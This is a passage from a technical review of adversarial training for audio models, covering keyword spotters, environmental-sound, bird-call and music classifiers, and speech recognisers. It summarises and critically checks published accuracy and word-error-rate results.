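These gains are large compared with the loss of one or two points of clean accuracy. The large networks did best, but they had 1,000 times more weights and were also pretrained on unlabelled speech, so the table doesn't show how much each difference helped.

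Guimarães and colleagues used a strong attack that combined three parts of the AutoAttack suite, its two PGD variants and FAB. They left out Square Attack, the part best able to detect misleading gradients in a network. There is no particular sign of misleading gradients here, but the robust accuracies are best read as upper limits.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a second experiment, which used adversarial training as a baseline on the ten spoken digits from Speech Commands. The perturbation budget was 0.002, or about 30 dB. An undefended classifier got 3% of the clips right under PGD-10. After training on PGD-10 examples, it got 86% right and still scored 100% on clean clips.

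Accuracy fell from 86% under the ten-step attack to 72% at 70 steps and 71% at 100, where it levelled off. A ten-step test alone would therefore have overstated the robustness by 15 points. Wu and colleagues also tried an attack that limits the perturbation's total size to 0.253 but lets the attacker spread it freely over the clip. That limit equals an RMS of 0.002 over 16,000 samples, so the noise was about as loud on average as in the first attack. Accuracy fell to 65%, probably because the attacker could concentrate the noise where it did the most damage.

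Their own defence, AudioPure, adds a little noise to each clip and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. With AudioPure, the classifier got 84% of clips right under both 100-step attacks and 97% of clean clips. But processing a one-second clip took a second on a desktop graphics card, ten times as long as the classifier alone, which rules AudioPure out for a battery-powered device that listens continuously. Adversarial training adds nothing to the running time, and it beat AudioPure (92% against 86%) under an attack that only queries the model.

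Wu and colleagues also rebuilt Joshi and colleagues' denoiser and put it in front of a frozen classifier. When the denoiser was trained on fresh attacks, the classifier's accuracy was 52% under PGD-10 and 41% under PGD-70, well below what adversarial training of the classifier itself achieved. Joshi and colleagues had found the denoiser more effective than adversarial training on a speech recogniser. Wu and colleagues gave their denoiser only 1,000 updates on fresh attacks, which may be too few for a fair comparison.

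All these tests use clips cut around a single word. López-Espejo and colleagues explain that a real keyword spotter usually processes overlapping segments of a continuous signal and combines several outputs before deciding. An attacker who wants to suppress a wake word may therefore have to fool several outputs in a row without knowing exactly where each segment begins. The robust accuracies above don't measure how well a model resists such an attack, or how many false alarms an attacker could cause in an hour.

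### Robust students from large teachers

The most robust networks in the table are far too big for a wake-word chip. Engineers often shrink a network by distillation, which means training a small "student" network to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" network assigns to each recording. Those probabilities are more informative than a label because they also show which other words a recording resembles.

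Guimarães and colleagues found that students trained with ordinary distillation learned accuracy from their teachers but not robustness. The TRADES-trained teachers got 94% to 95% of attacked clips right. Their students got 4% to 7%, slightly less than the students of undefended teachers. This makes sense because the student copies the teacher only on unattacked clips. Its outputs can match the teacher's on those clips and still change abruptly when an attack alters the clips slightly.

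Attempts to transfer robustness through distillation have had mixed results in image classification. *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, by Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), reports that a teacher with 44% robust accuracy produced a student with 38%, even though the student learned only from clean images. A larger teacher with 46% produced a student with 5%, and on a harder 100-class image dataset, a teacher with 28% produced a student with 1%. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also reports that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness. It proposes training the student to match the teacher's input gradients, so that both networks respond similarly to small input changes.

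Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, ARD, is to attack the student during distillation. The student receives the altered input and is trained to match the teacher's output for the clean one. A later method, RSLAD, also uses the teacher's probabilities to compute the attack. On the 12 keyword labels, ARD students scored 74% to 80% under attack and RSLAD students 76% to 82%. The same small networks had scored 79% and 80% when trained with TRADES and no teacher, so the teachers contributed very little.

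VIC-KD, the method that Guimarães and colleagues proposed, matches the networks' internal vectors instead of their output probabilities. For each recording, the training program makes two random variants, for example by adding noise or echo, changing the speed, or cutting out short pieces. The teacher receives one variant. The student receives the other, with an adversarial perturbation on top. The teacher's layers are averaged, with learned weights and over time, into one vector Z, and an extra layer converts the student's representation into a vector Z′ of the same length. The distillation loss has three parts:

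variance(Z′) + invariance(Z, Z′) + covariance(Z′)

The invariance term is the mean squared difference between the two vectors, so minimising it moves the student's vector for an attacked clip towards the teacher's vector for an unattacked one. Used alone, this term can lead the student to produce nearly the same vector for every clip, so the variance term makes the vectors differ across the batch. The covariance term discourages several entries of the vector from carrying the same information, which matters because the student has so little capacity. Training minimises a weighted average of this loss and the TRADES loss, and the extra layer is removed afterwards.

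The XVector students reached 85% to 86% accuracy under attack, about six points above TRADES at best, and the TC-ResNet students reached 83% to 84%. On clean clips, the XVector students scored 96% to 97%, about the same as with ordinary training.

Some of this improvement comes from the varied recordings. When Guimarães and colleagues trained ARD and RSLAD on the same recordings, with WavLM as teacher and TC-ResNet as student, both beat the TRADES baseline. VIC-KD still did best, and it beat the baseline even without the varied recordings. The students also trained for 250 epochs, compared with 100 for the baseline, which slightly inflates the six-point improvement.

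VIC-KD took four times as long to train as RSLAD, but the student runs at the same speed whichever method trained it. A laboratory can skip adversarial training of the teacher, because XVector students reached 86% whether or not their teachers were adversarially trained.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, offer a possible reason why robust teachers help so little. In their image experiments, a teacher with 74% robust accuracy produced a student with 44%, while a weaker teacher with 57% produced a student with 52%. Only 20% of the student's adversarial examples also worked on the stronger teacher, compared with 98% on the weaker one. The stronger teacher therefore gave very confident answers on inputs that were hard for its student, and the student overfitted to those answers. It is unclear whether the same happens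 in keyword spotting, particularly with VIC-KD, which doesn't use the teacher's probabilities.

### Why the gains are larger than in transcription

The obvious explanation is that a keyword spotter makes one decision and a recogniser makes many. *TransferBreaker* attributes the high word error rates that remain after adversarial fine-tuning partly to the dependence between Whisper's word pieces, since training has to make all of them stable at once. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

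Length alone cannot be the reason, since WER is already an average over words. Suppose an attack changes each word of a 20-word sentence independently with 20% probability. Only about 1% of sentences would be transcribed correctly, but the WER would be 20%, which is equivalent to a keyword spotter with 80% robust accuracy. Length raises WER only if errors spread, for instance when one wrong word makes the decoder more likely to get the next one wrong. A classifier with one output cannot make these follow-on errors or insert extra words.

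The number of labels seems to affect robust accuracy less than one might expect, at least when there are few labels. When Guimarães and colleagues went from 12 labels to 35, the robust accuracy of their TRADES-trained networks fell by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

The best evidence comes from *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026). They adversarially trained the same pretrained network, wav2vec 2.0 Large, on four tasks that each need one label per recording. The perturbation's RMS could be up to 3.2% of the speech's (an SNR of 30 dB). A recording counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all four 50-step attacks, including two tailored to the classifier.

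| Task | Clean accuracy: ordinary → adversarial | Robust accuracy: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 95.2% → 91.0% | 5.5% → 82.9% |
| Intent of a spoken command | 94.1% → 90.8% | 2.7% → 77.5% |
| Speaker's identity | 87.6% → 82.1% | 0.5% → 53.0% |
| Speaker's emotion | 67.5% → 62.6% | 0.8% → 38.7% |

The emotion task has only four labels, yet its robust accuracy was the lowest of all. One decision from a short list is therefore not enough to make a task easy to defend. Mousavi and colleagues give a condition that suggests what else is needed. With a linear classifier on top of the network, the answer cannot change if

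‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ < m(x)

Here z is the network's internal vector for the recording and m is the distance from that vector to the nearest decision boundary. Adversarial training can reduce the left side or increase the right. Words such as "left" and "stop" differ in most of their sounds, so a network can probably place them far apart. Anger and excitement in a voice are much closer, and even clean recordings often end up on the wrong side of the boundary. Keyword spotting may therefore gain so much partly because its labels are distinct, but this is an inference from four tasks that also differ in their recordings and amount of training data.

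Keyword spotters also take little compute to train. All of Speech Commands lasts about 28 hours, and Guimarães and colleagues could train their small networks for 100 passes. The recognisers in *TransferBreaker* were trained for four passes, although doubling that helped only slightly.

Finally, part of the contrast comes from how loud the perturbations were. The keyword tests used SNRs of about 30 to 32 dB, while the worst results for recognisers came at 27 dB and below. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned Conformer also did well at 36 dB, though against a much weaker attack. A fair comparison would need the same attack at the same SNR on both kinds of model.

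### Arabic letter sounds

Single letters are shorter than keywords, and they sound much more alike. In *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations*, Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues (2025) sought software that could tell learners which Arabic sounds they mispronounce. They collected about 10,000 recordings through an app. Each is a consonant with one of three short vowels or none, which makes 112 classes.

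An Arabic version of wav2vec 2.0 converted each recording into a sequence of vectors, which the researchers averaged into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. A small three-layer network then chose the class and got about 66% of the test recordings right. A perturbation with an ε of 0.05 cut accuracy to 32%. After PGD training, the attack reduced accuracy by only 9%. However, the training lowered accuracy on clean test recordings to 59%, a larger drop than in any of the keyword experiments, although the abstract describes clean accuracy as preserved.

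The attack also appears to have altered the averaged vectors rather than the sound. Training therefore takes very little computation, because each attack step runs through three small layers and not through wav2vec 2.0. But the ε of 0.05 has no equivalent in decibels, and some of the altered vectors may not correspond to any recording. Zaatiti and colleagues expect the training to help with background noise, speaking speed and different microphones as well. Their attack results don't test that, and they don't show how far a quiet change to the waveform could move the averaged vector. If such a change can move the vector's values by much more than 0.05, an attacker who plays real audio could get around the defence.

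## Classifiers of environmental sounds and animal calls

Adversarial training of classifiers for city noises and other everyday sounds cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to between 49% and 59%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 10% to 24% on average. It made bird-call classifiers more accurate on recordings from new places but gave them little protection against a ten-step attack.

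### Sounds as pictures

Many of these classifiers are image networks. A spectrogram can be drawn as a picture, with colour showing energy, so engineers can take a network trained on photographs, replace its first and last layers, and train it on spectrograms. This is useful because collections of labelled sounds are small. ESC-50, a standard collection, has only 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) noted in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* that AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks built for photographs, had the best accuracy on ESC-50 and two similar collections.

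Researchers could then reuse image attacks as well, since FGSM and its successors change the pixels of a spectrogram just as they change those of a photograph. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also thought raw audio was too large to attack easily, because five seconds at 22,050 samples per second contains 110,250 values. But the same laboratory's spectrograms a year later had 1.2 million pixels each, and Carlini and Wagner had already attacked waveforms successfully, which weakens the argument.

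To change pixels directly, an attacker needs access to the software between the microphone and the network. Without that access, an attacker must turn the altered features into playable audio, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier. This problem affects most of the results below.

### FGSM training on everyday sounds

Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, trained six image networks on ESC-50 and on UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes, including sirens, drilling and barking dogs. They turned each sound into a Fourier spectrogram, made from frames of equal length, and a wavelet spectrogram, which compares the sound with a short pulse stretched to different lengths, so it gives precise timing for high notes and precise pitch for low ones. They also made a version of each spectrogram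 with added "tonnetz" features, which summarize the sound's harmony.

They trained only on FGSM examples because stronger attacks would have taken too much time and memory. Their loss function used only the altered pictures, which may have worsened the drop in accuracy on clean ones.

Their six test attacks were much stronger than FGSM. Two were versions of the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. The saliency-map attack changes a few influential pixels, and DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary by treating it as a straight line. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack and one that estimates gradients by querying the network. They tuned the attacks to fool the original networks more than 90% of the time, which took a total change of at most 3. Attacks after adversarial training had the same limit of 3, and the table gives averages over the six networks.

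| Sounds | Picture | Ordinary accuracy | Drop after training | Fooling rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Fourier | 67.5% | 10.3 | 52.6% |
| ESC-50 | Wavelet | 68.9% | 13.6 | 53.0% |
| ESC-50 | Fourier and harmony | 68.2% | 23.3 | 53.7% |
| ESC-50 | Wavelet and harmony | 68.8% | 20.1 | 52.6% |
| UrbanSound8K | Fourier | 88.0% | 15.6 | 55.2% |
| UrbanSound8K | Wavelet | 89.1% | 17.0 | 54.7% |
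| UrbanSound8K | Fourier and harmony | 88.4% | 22.3 | 52.8% |
| UrbanSound8K | Wavelet and harmony | 89.4% | 24.1 | 55.5% |

The most accurate network fell from 91.4% to 65.3% on UrbanSound8K, if the drops are in percentage points, as seems most likely. That is a much larger drop than the one or two points that keyword spotters lost.

Adding harmony improved ordinary accuracy by less than a point at best, but increased the drop after training by 6 to 13 points. This is possibly because an attack on the picture can alter the harmony and the spectrogram independently, although both come from the same sound. The network would then be trained on contradictory pictures that no recording could produce.

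The fooling rates probably make the defence look stronger than it is. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues averaged them over all six attacks, whereas a real attacker would pick whichever one worked. Most of the attacks were also targeted, which probably lowers the rates further. When the researchers removed the limit of 3, the attacks again fooled every network more than 90% of the time, though they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before adversarial training, or about twice as large on average.

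It is unclear whether a listener would notice that doubling. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues do not report converting the altered spectrograms back into sound, and their limit of 3 has no equivalent in decibels. The experiment therefore measures how well the networks resist changes to spectrogram images, and is much weaker evidence of how well they would resist an attack played through a loudspeaker.

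### How much the picture matters by itself

Two years later, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) compared ways of turning sound into images, without any adversarial training. The main network was ResNet-18. The study added two more kinds of image, one showing the mel spectrogram and the other made from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a few dozen numbers per frame that describe the broad shape of the spectrum and discard the detail. The table shows the most accurate setting for each kind of image on UrbanSound8K, with the fooling rate averaged over six attacks.

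| Picture | Accuracy | Fooling rate | Gradient computations, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.3% | 97.5% | 2,791 |
| Mel | 90.2% | 95.5% | 3,521 |
| Fourier | 92.2% | 96.7% | 3,342 |
| Wavelet | 94.7% | 93.4% | 4,684 |

The choice of audio representation changed the fooling rate by only about four points. It had more effect on the computation required, since the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 68% more gradient computations against wavelets than against MFCCs, but that would hardly stop a patient attacker. However, the attacks had large budgets that almost guaranteed high fooling rates, and a test at a fixed small budget might have shown clearer differences between the representations.

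Esmaeilpour and colleagues concluded that more accurate models are easier to fool. This was often true when comparing different settings for the same kind of picture, but wavelets were both the most accurate choice in the table and the hardest to attack.

Wavelets did worst against transferred attacks. Averaged over the three datasets and three networks, 69% of the adversarial wavelet examples made for one network also fooled another, compared with 62% for Fourier spectrograms and 58% for MFCCs. The best representation therefore depends on whether the attacker has the network's weights.

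Redrawing the Fourier spectrograms of UrbanSound8K in a different colour scheme reduced the fooling rate to 75%, but accuracy fell to 72%. The sound itself did not change, so robustness to pixel changes may not indicate robustness to noise.

In a brief additional test, attacks on networks that take the waveform directly lowered performance by 30% on average. Multiplying the altered waveform by a small random number restored the correct label. This changes only the volume, so the attacks were fragile, and a stronger attack might still have worked.

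### Music

In the earliest of these experiments, *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) trained networks to recognise ten genres of Latin music. Their attack slightly changed the spectrogram, replaced it with a nearby one that a real sound could produce, and repeated this up to 100 times. It could make the changes as loud as necessary. The attack was too slow for training, so they used single gradient steps there and skipped the conversion to valid sound.

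The training barely improved robustness. A simple network's accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 6%, while its accuracy on clean music fell from 63% to 55%. A convolutional network stayed at 21% under attack and fell from 63% to 56% on clean music. The attacker needed about the same amount of noise before and after training. Kereliuk and colleagues suggested that there are too many adversarial examples for training on a few of them to help. The weakness of one-step training, which researchers understood better a few years later, is at least as good an explanation.

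Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) had more success with a many-step attack in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*. Their networks rated emotions such as tension and tenderness in 360 excerpts from film soundtracks. Every fifth pass through the data included adversarial examples made with up to 50 steps. This made the ratings clearly more stable under attacks at about 32 to 37 dB. On clean music, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for one network and from 0.70 to 0.66 for another.

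A third network was about as robust without adversarial training. It first estimated seven musical qualities, including melodiousness and dissonance, and then computed the emotions from them. Hoedt and colleagues attribute its robustness to this design. They ruled out the narrow seven-value layer itself as the cause, because a network with the same layer but no musical labels was easy to attack. But the robust network had also learned from 5,000 labelled excerpts instead of 360, which may explain part of the result. Its correlation on clean audio was 0.67, no better than that of the adversarially trained networks.

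Capping the undefended networks' outputs to the 0-to-1 range of the human ratings would also have limited their error under attack. Nothing kept the outputs in that range, and some went far outside it when the networks were attacked.

*Music Auto-Tagging with Robust Music Representation Learned via Domain Adversarial Training* (2024) deals with music mixed with background noise. Domain adversarial training, whose name is confusingly similar to adversarial training, usually means training a network to produce features that don't reveal which kind of recording they came from. It doesn't involve attacking the input.

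### Bird calls in new places

Most training recordings of birds come from people who point a microphone at one bird. Recorders that conservationists leave in the wild pick up several birds at once, often far away and behind other noise. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch et al., 2025) tested whether adversarial training helps a classifier cope with the shift from the first kind of recording to the second, using BirdSet, a benchmark built around that shift.

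Two versions of an image network with 88 million weights were trained. The first, ConvNeXt, has an ordinary final layer. The second, AudioProtoPNet, compares parts of the spectrogram with learned examples of each species, called prototypes, so an expert can check which sound led to an answer.

The perturbation changed the log-mel spectrogram, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, by up to 0.1 per value. If the original values are decibels, as their mean and spread suggest, this is about 1.3 dB. The training combined a single FGSM step with a penalty like the one in TRADES, and it also perturbed the network's weights:

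min over θ of max over v of the average of [ L(f(x; θ+v), y) + L(f(x+δ; θ+v), f(x; θ+v)) ]

Here v is a change of at most 0.5% to the weights of each layer, chosen to raise the loss. Training therefore favours weights that still work after a small change. In one variant, δ raised the classification loss. In the other, δ was computed without the labels and moved the network's internal vectors away from those of the clean clip.

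The score is mean average precision. For each species, the network ranks all the clips by its confidence score for that species. If only two clips contain the species and they rank first and fourth, the precision at those places is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The final score averages this over all species. The table shows results on clean recordings for the variant that used labels. "Shift" estimates how much the test recordings of a species differ from its training recordings.

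| Test recordings | Shift | ConvNeXt: ordinary → adversarial | AudioProtoPNet: ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 7,945 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
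| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

The label-free variant gained less, with averages of 0.39 and 0.41. All these gains were in addition to any from ordinary augmentation with background noise, volume changes and masked spectrograms. The results were weaker on another measure, the share of clips in which the network's first choice was correct. This share rose from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet, but in the High Sierra Nevada it fell from 61% to 53% for ConvNeXt.

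### Why might it help with a new microphone?

Microphones differ in how strongly they pick up each frequency. On a logarithmic scale, the difference adds a constant to each band of the spectrogram. Training against every pattern of changes up to 1.3 dB should therefore make a network less sensitive to small differences between microphones.

Larger differences are outside the budget, and a noisy forest can raise a silent part of the spectrogram by far more than 1.3 dB. Adversarial training can therefore help with a new habitat only indirectly. A network may learn to separate species by fine details that are present in close-up recordings but disappear at a distance. Attacks tend to disturb such details, so adversarial training may lead the network to rely on more robust features. Heinrich and colleagues make a similar argument.

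The evidence that adversarial training helps with changed conditions is suggestive at best. If it does, the gain should be largest where the shift is largest. The rank correlation between shift and gain was 0.75 for the label-free variant and 0.43 for the variant in the table. With only seven test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Sapsucker Woods had the largest average gain but a below-average shift.

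A bigger doubt is how much of the gain comes from the changes to the input. In the tests used to choose the budget, on recordings from the Powdermill Nature Reserve, a budget of 0.1 raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and AudioProtoPNet's from 0.49 to 0.59. A budget of 0.001 already raised them to 0.53 and 0.56, though it allows changes of only about 0.01 dB, which can hardly prepare a network for a different microphone. Much of the gain may come from perturbing the weights or from another part of the training. The study does not test these parts separately, and it reports a single selected run for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

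The networks remained easy to fool, though few people have a reason to attack a bird recorder. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.01, a tenth of the training budget, AudioProtoPNet kept roughly a third of its clean score after adversarial training and a fifth after ordinary training. At 0.05, every network kept less than a fifth of its clean score. Failure at half the training budget would be expected if the networks had mainly learned to resist FGSM's single step.

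Adversarially trained models resisted attacks on their internal vectors much better than ordinarily trained ones. Under an attack that ignored the labels, with a budget of 0.05, AudioProtoPNet kept about 63% of its score, compared with 20% after ordinary training. Its prototypes also became harder to manipulate. When an attack with a budget of 0.1 tried to make clips resemble a randomly chosen prototype, the network kept about 60% of its score instead of 37%, and its internal vectors moved much less towards the false match.

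## What happens to accuracy on clean speech

Adversarial training has made some speech recognisers more accurate on ordinary recordings and others less so. Researchers who wanted better recognition reported a lower WER, mostly on noisy speech. Those who wanted to protect against attacks nearly always reported a higher clean WER, by 0.2 to almost 7 points.

### Better recognition in noise

Sun and colleagues reported the best-known gain in 2018, on Aurora-4, a collection of sentences read from the Wall Street Journal. Their 7,138 training recordings came from two kinds of microphone, and some already contained noise at SNRs of 10 to 20 dB. They trained one recogniser on these recordings alone and another with FGSM examples added, and did not test either against attacks. They chose the perturbation budget of 0.3 by trying several values on separate recordings.

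| Test recordings | Ordinary training | With FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noisy | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Clean, different microphone | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noisy, different microphone | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| Average | 11.05% | 9.49% |

The average weights each set by its size, and the noisy sets are six times as large as the clean ones, so the hardest set accounts for over 90% of the improvement.

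Accuracy on the clean set fell slightly. Its 330 sentences average about 16 words, so the drop amounts to about 16 more errors, few enough to be chance. But the same thing happened in a second experiment, where a "teacher" network trained on clean recordings guided a "student" network that was given noisy versions of them. The student's clean WER was 2.86% without extra examples, 3.08% with FGSM examples and 3.62% with random steps of the same size. Training on altered features therefore seems to reduce clean accuracy a little even when the alterations are random, and FGSM reduced it less than the random steps did.

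Gains were smaller on CHiME-4, a set of tablet recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. WER fell from 30.6% to 28.8% on real recordings and from 26.6% to 25.2% on simulated ones. Recordings from buses, the hardest condition, again improved most, with WER falling from 44.0% to 41.0%, compared with a drop from 18.7% to 18.2% on streets.

*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) also reports better accuracy on clean speech. On TED-LIUM, a dataset of over 200 hours of recorded talks, adversarial training lowered clean WER from 18.3% to 16.5%. Under a one-step attack on the features, the best adversarially trained recogniser had a WER of 57%, compared with about 90% for the undefended one.

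The 1.8-point gain comes from an uneven comparison, because the baseline used a language model to choose likely words and the 16.5% result did not. The gain is similar in an even comparison, at 2.1 points if neither uses a language model and 1.7 if both do.

A more serious problem is that the baseline was a different network, taken from a toolkit's published results. It had 50 million weights, while the adversarially trained recognisers had 14 million. The experiment had no 14-million-weight recogniser trained without attacks, so the improvement may have come from a smaller network overfitting less on 200 hours of speech. Attacks were also rare in training. The first five of ten epochs had none, and after that each batch had a 5% chance of gaining an altered copy, so few examples that they seem unlikely to have removed a tenth of the errors.

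The results with white noise are also consistent with the trained recogniser being a generally better network. Its lead was 2.6 points at 30 dB and 2.5 points at 5 dB, close to its lead on clean speech. The 33-point gain under attack is much too large to explain this way, although the test attack closely resembled the one used in training.

### Perturbing phonemes

Two methods from 2023 were designed to improve accuracy by using adversarial examples without reducing it on clean speech. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) moved the perturbation inside the recogniser. Its method, WAPAT, uses SpeechLM, a pretrained network whose first part turns speech into a representation of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. WAPAT freezes that part and changes each value it produces by at most 0.01.

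To choose the change, the program first makes a second version of the recording with one everyday distortion: a different pitch, added noise, a missing frequency band, silenced pieces or room echo. It computes a one-step perturbation for each version, called η for the original and η′ for the distorted one. It then takes another gradient step that increases

CTC(z, y) − KL(p(z + η), p(z′ + η′))

Here z and z′ are the phoneme representations of the two versions, y is the transcript and p is the recogniser's predictions. The first term makes the perturbation harmful. The second favours perturbations that affect both versions similarly, so the attack doesn't rely on a quirk of one recording. The recogniser then trains on the perturbed representation of the original.

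After fine-tuning on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, WAPAT had a word error rate (WER) of 3.32% on clean speech, compared with 3.34% without adversarial training. The difference is about ten words out of some 52,000, so WAPAT preserved clean accuracy but didn't improve it. A comparison method that perturbed the waveform had a WER of 3.36%, so the phoneme representation may not be why clean accuracy was preserved.

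The improvement came on eight other datasets, which include meetings, company earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. Training with both adversarial phoneme perturbations and everyday distortions lowered average WER on these datasets from 36.5% to 32.6%. The distortions alone, used as ordinary training data, helped more than the perturbations alone, lowering WER to 34.2% compared with 35.2%.

Some of the published averages don't match the individual scores. For SpecAugment, a standard method that masks strips of the spectrogram, the published average is 36.2%, but the eight scores average 35.0%, which reduces WAPAT's lead from 3.6 points to 2.5. About two-thirds of the 2.5 points comes from the noisy CHiME-4 recordings, where WER was 45.5% with SpecAugment and 32.7% with WAPAT.

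### A network that generates the perturbations

Kim, Shim and Chang (2023), in *General-purpose Adversarial Training for Enhanced Automatic Speech Recognition Model Generalization*, replaced the gradient attack with a small convolutional network, the converter. It receives the recogniser's input features and returns altered ones. The two networks train together on opposite goals:

- recogniser: minimise L(clean features) + L(converted features)
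- converter: minimise −L(converted features) + α · (mean squared change to the features)

The converter is trained to make the recogniser fail, but it incurs a penalty for every change it makes to a recording. With α set to 1,000, the penalty for large changes is high. This method, GPAT, sets no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so the converter can alter some recordings more than others. It also needs no separate attack passes, because a single backward pass can update both the recogniser and, with the sign of the gradient reversed, the converter. The converter is no longer needed after training.

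GPAT still takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because the recogniser processes every recording twice, once clean and once converted. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 with GPAT took 25.1 hours, compared with 11.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 28.6 for virtual adversarial training, which penalises the model when small changes to the input change its predictions.

Kim and colleagues tested GPAT on LibriSpeech, whose test recordings come in an easier "clean" set and a harder "other" set.

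| Recogniser | Training speech | Clean set | Other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 hours | 11.3% → 9.9% | 25.3% → 23.4% |
| Transformer | 960 hours | 5.0% → 4.7% | 10.9% → 10.6% |
| Conformer | 100 hours | 8.6% → 8.1% | 22.0% → 20.8% |
| Conformer | 960 hours | 2.3% → 2.2% | 5.2% → 5.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 100 hours | 6.1% → 5.3% | 13.3% → 12.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 hours | 3.4% → 3.1% | 8.5% → 8.2% |
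| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 100 hours | 3.1% → 3.1% | 6.3% → 6.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 960 hours | 2.2% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 4.4% |

Many of these gains are small, but they are consistent, and they came on top of SpecAugment.

The penalty on large changes was essential. When Kim and colleagues removed it and kept only the adversarial goal, the clean WER of wav2vec 2.0 Base rose from 6.1% to 6.4%. When they kept only the penalty, WER fell to 5.8%, even though the converter soon returned its input unchanged. So 0.3 points of the full method's 0.8-point gain appeared without any real perturbation, perhaps because the recogniser trained on each recording twice.

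### What protection from attacks costs

Clean WER usually rose in studies aimed at security. The table compares ordinary with adversarial training and gives both results where Joshi and colleagues measured a system twice.

| Study | Recogniser and training | Clean WER |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Conformer, fine-tuned | 4.5% → 4.7%, 5.0% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Conformer and denoiser, both fine-tuned | 4.5% → 5.2%, 5.2% |
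| Joshi and colleagues | Denoiser fine-tuned, Conformer frozen | 4.5% → 5.6%, 5.7% |
| Huq and colleagues | FGSM | 28.8% → 33.7% |
| Huq and colleagues | PGD | 28.8% → 33.2% |
| Huq and colleagues | Feature scattering | 28.8% → 30.0% |
| Huq and colleagues | mixPGD | 28.8% → 29.0% |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Whisper small, four methods | 4.8% → 5.7% to 5.9% |
| *TransferBreaker*, mean of three languages | Whisper medium | 15.6% → 19.0% |
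| *TransferBreaker*, mean of three languages | Whisper large-v3 turbo | 15.7% → 17.5% |
| *TransferBreaker*, mean of three languages | wav2vec 2.0 | 18.3% → 24.0% |
| *TransferBreaker*, mean of three languages | MMS, Meta's multilingual recogniser | 15.9% → 20.5% |

Joshi and colleagues' figures are too imprecise to rank defences with similar scores. Their 100 test recordings contain about 2,000 words, so the rise from 4.5% to 4.7% is about four more word errors. Part of that rise comes from the random noise in every defence, which alone raised clean WER to 4.7% in one run and 4.8% in the other. Fine-tuning the recogniser therefore added at most a few errors.

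Of the three, freezing the recogniser added the most errors on clean speech, about 23. This is surprising, because Joshi and colleagues froze it partly to protect its accuracy on clean speech. The denoiser presumably removed or distorted some of the speech along with the perturbation, and the frozen recogniser could not adapt to the change.

In the mixPGD experiment, WER on clean speech rose under all four kinds of adversarial training, but the character error rate fell, from 11.3% to 10.6% with PGD and to 9.3% with mixPGD. A word counts as wrong whether one letter is wrong or all of them are, and the PGD-trained recogniser made fewer character errors but spread them over more words. If words average five characters, it made about 1.6 character errors per wrong word, compared with about two for the ordinary recogniser. Huq and colleagues used a simple decoder with no language model to correct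 single wrong letters. With a better decoder, WER on clean speech might have risen less, or even fallen.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* seems to report a gain on Mandarin, where the character error rate was 6.3% for the undefended recogniser and between 5.2% and 5.9% for the four adversarially trained ones. But the undefended recogniser was fine-tuned on the dataset's development recordings and the others on its training recordings, which could explain the whole difference. The English comparison also has a weakness, because the undefended recogniser was the public Whisper small, without ordinary fine-tuning to match the adversarial fine-tuning of the others.

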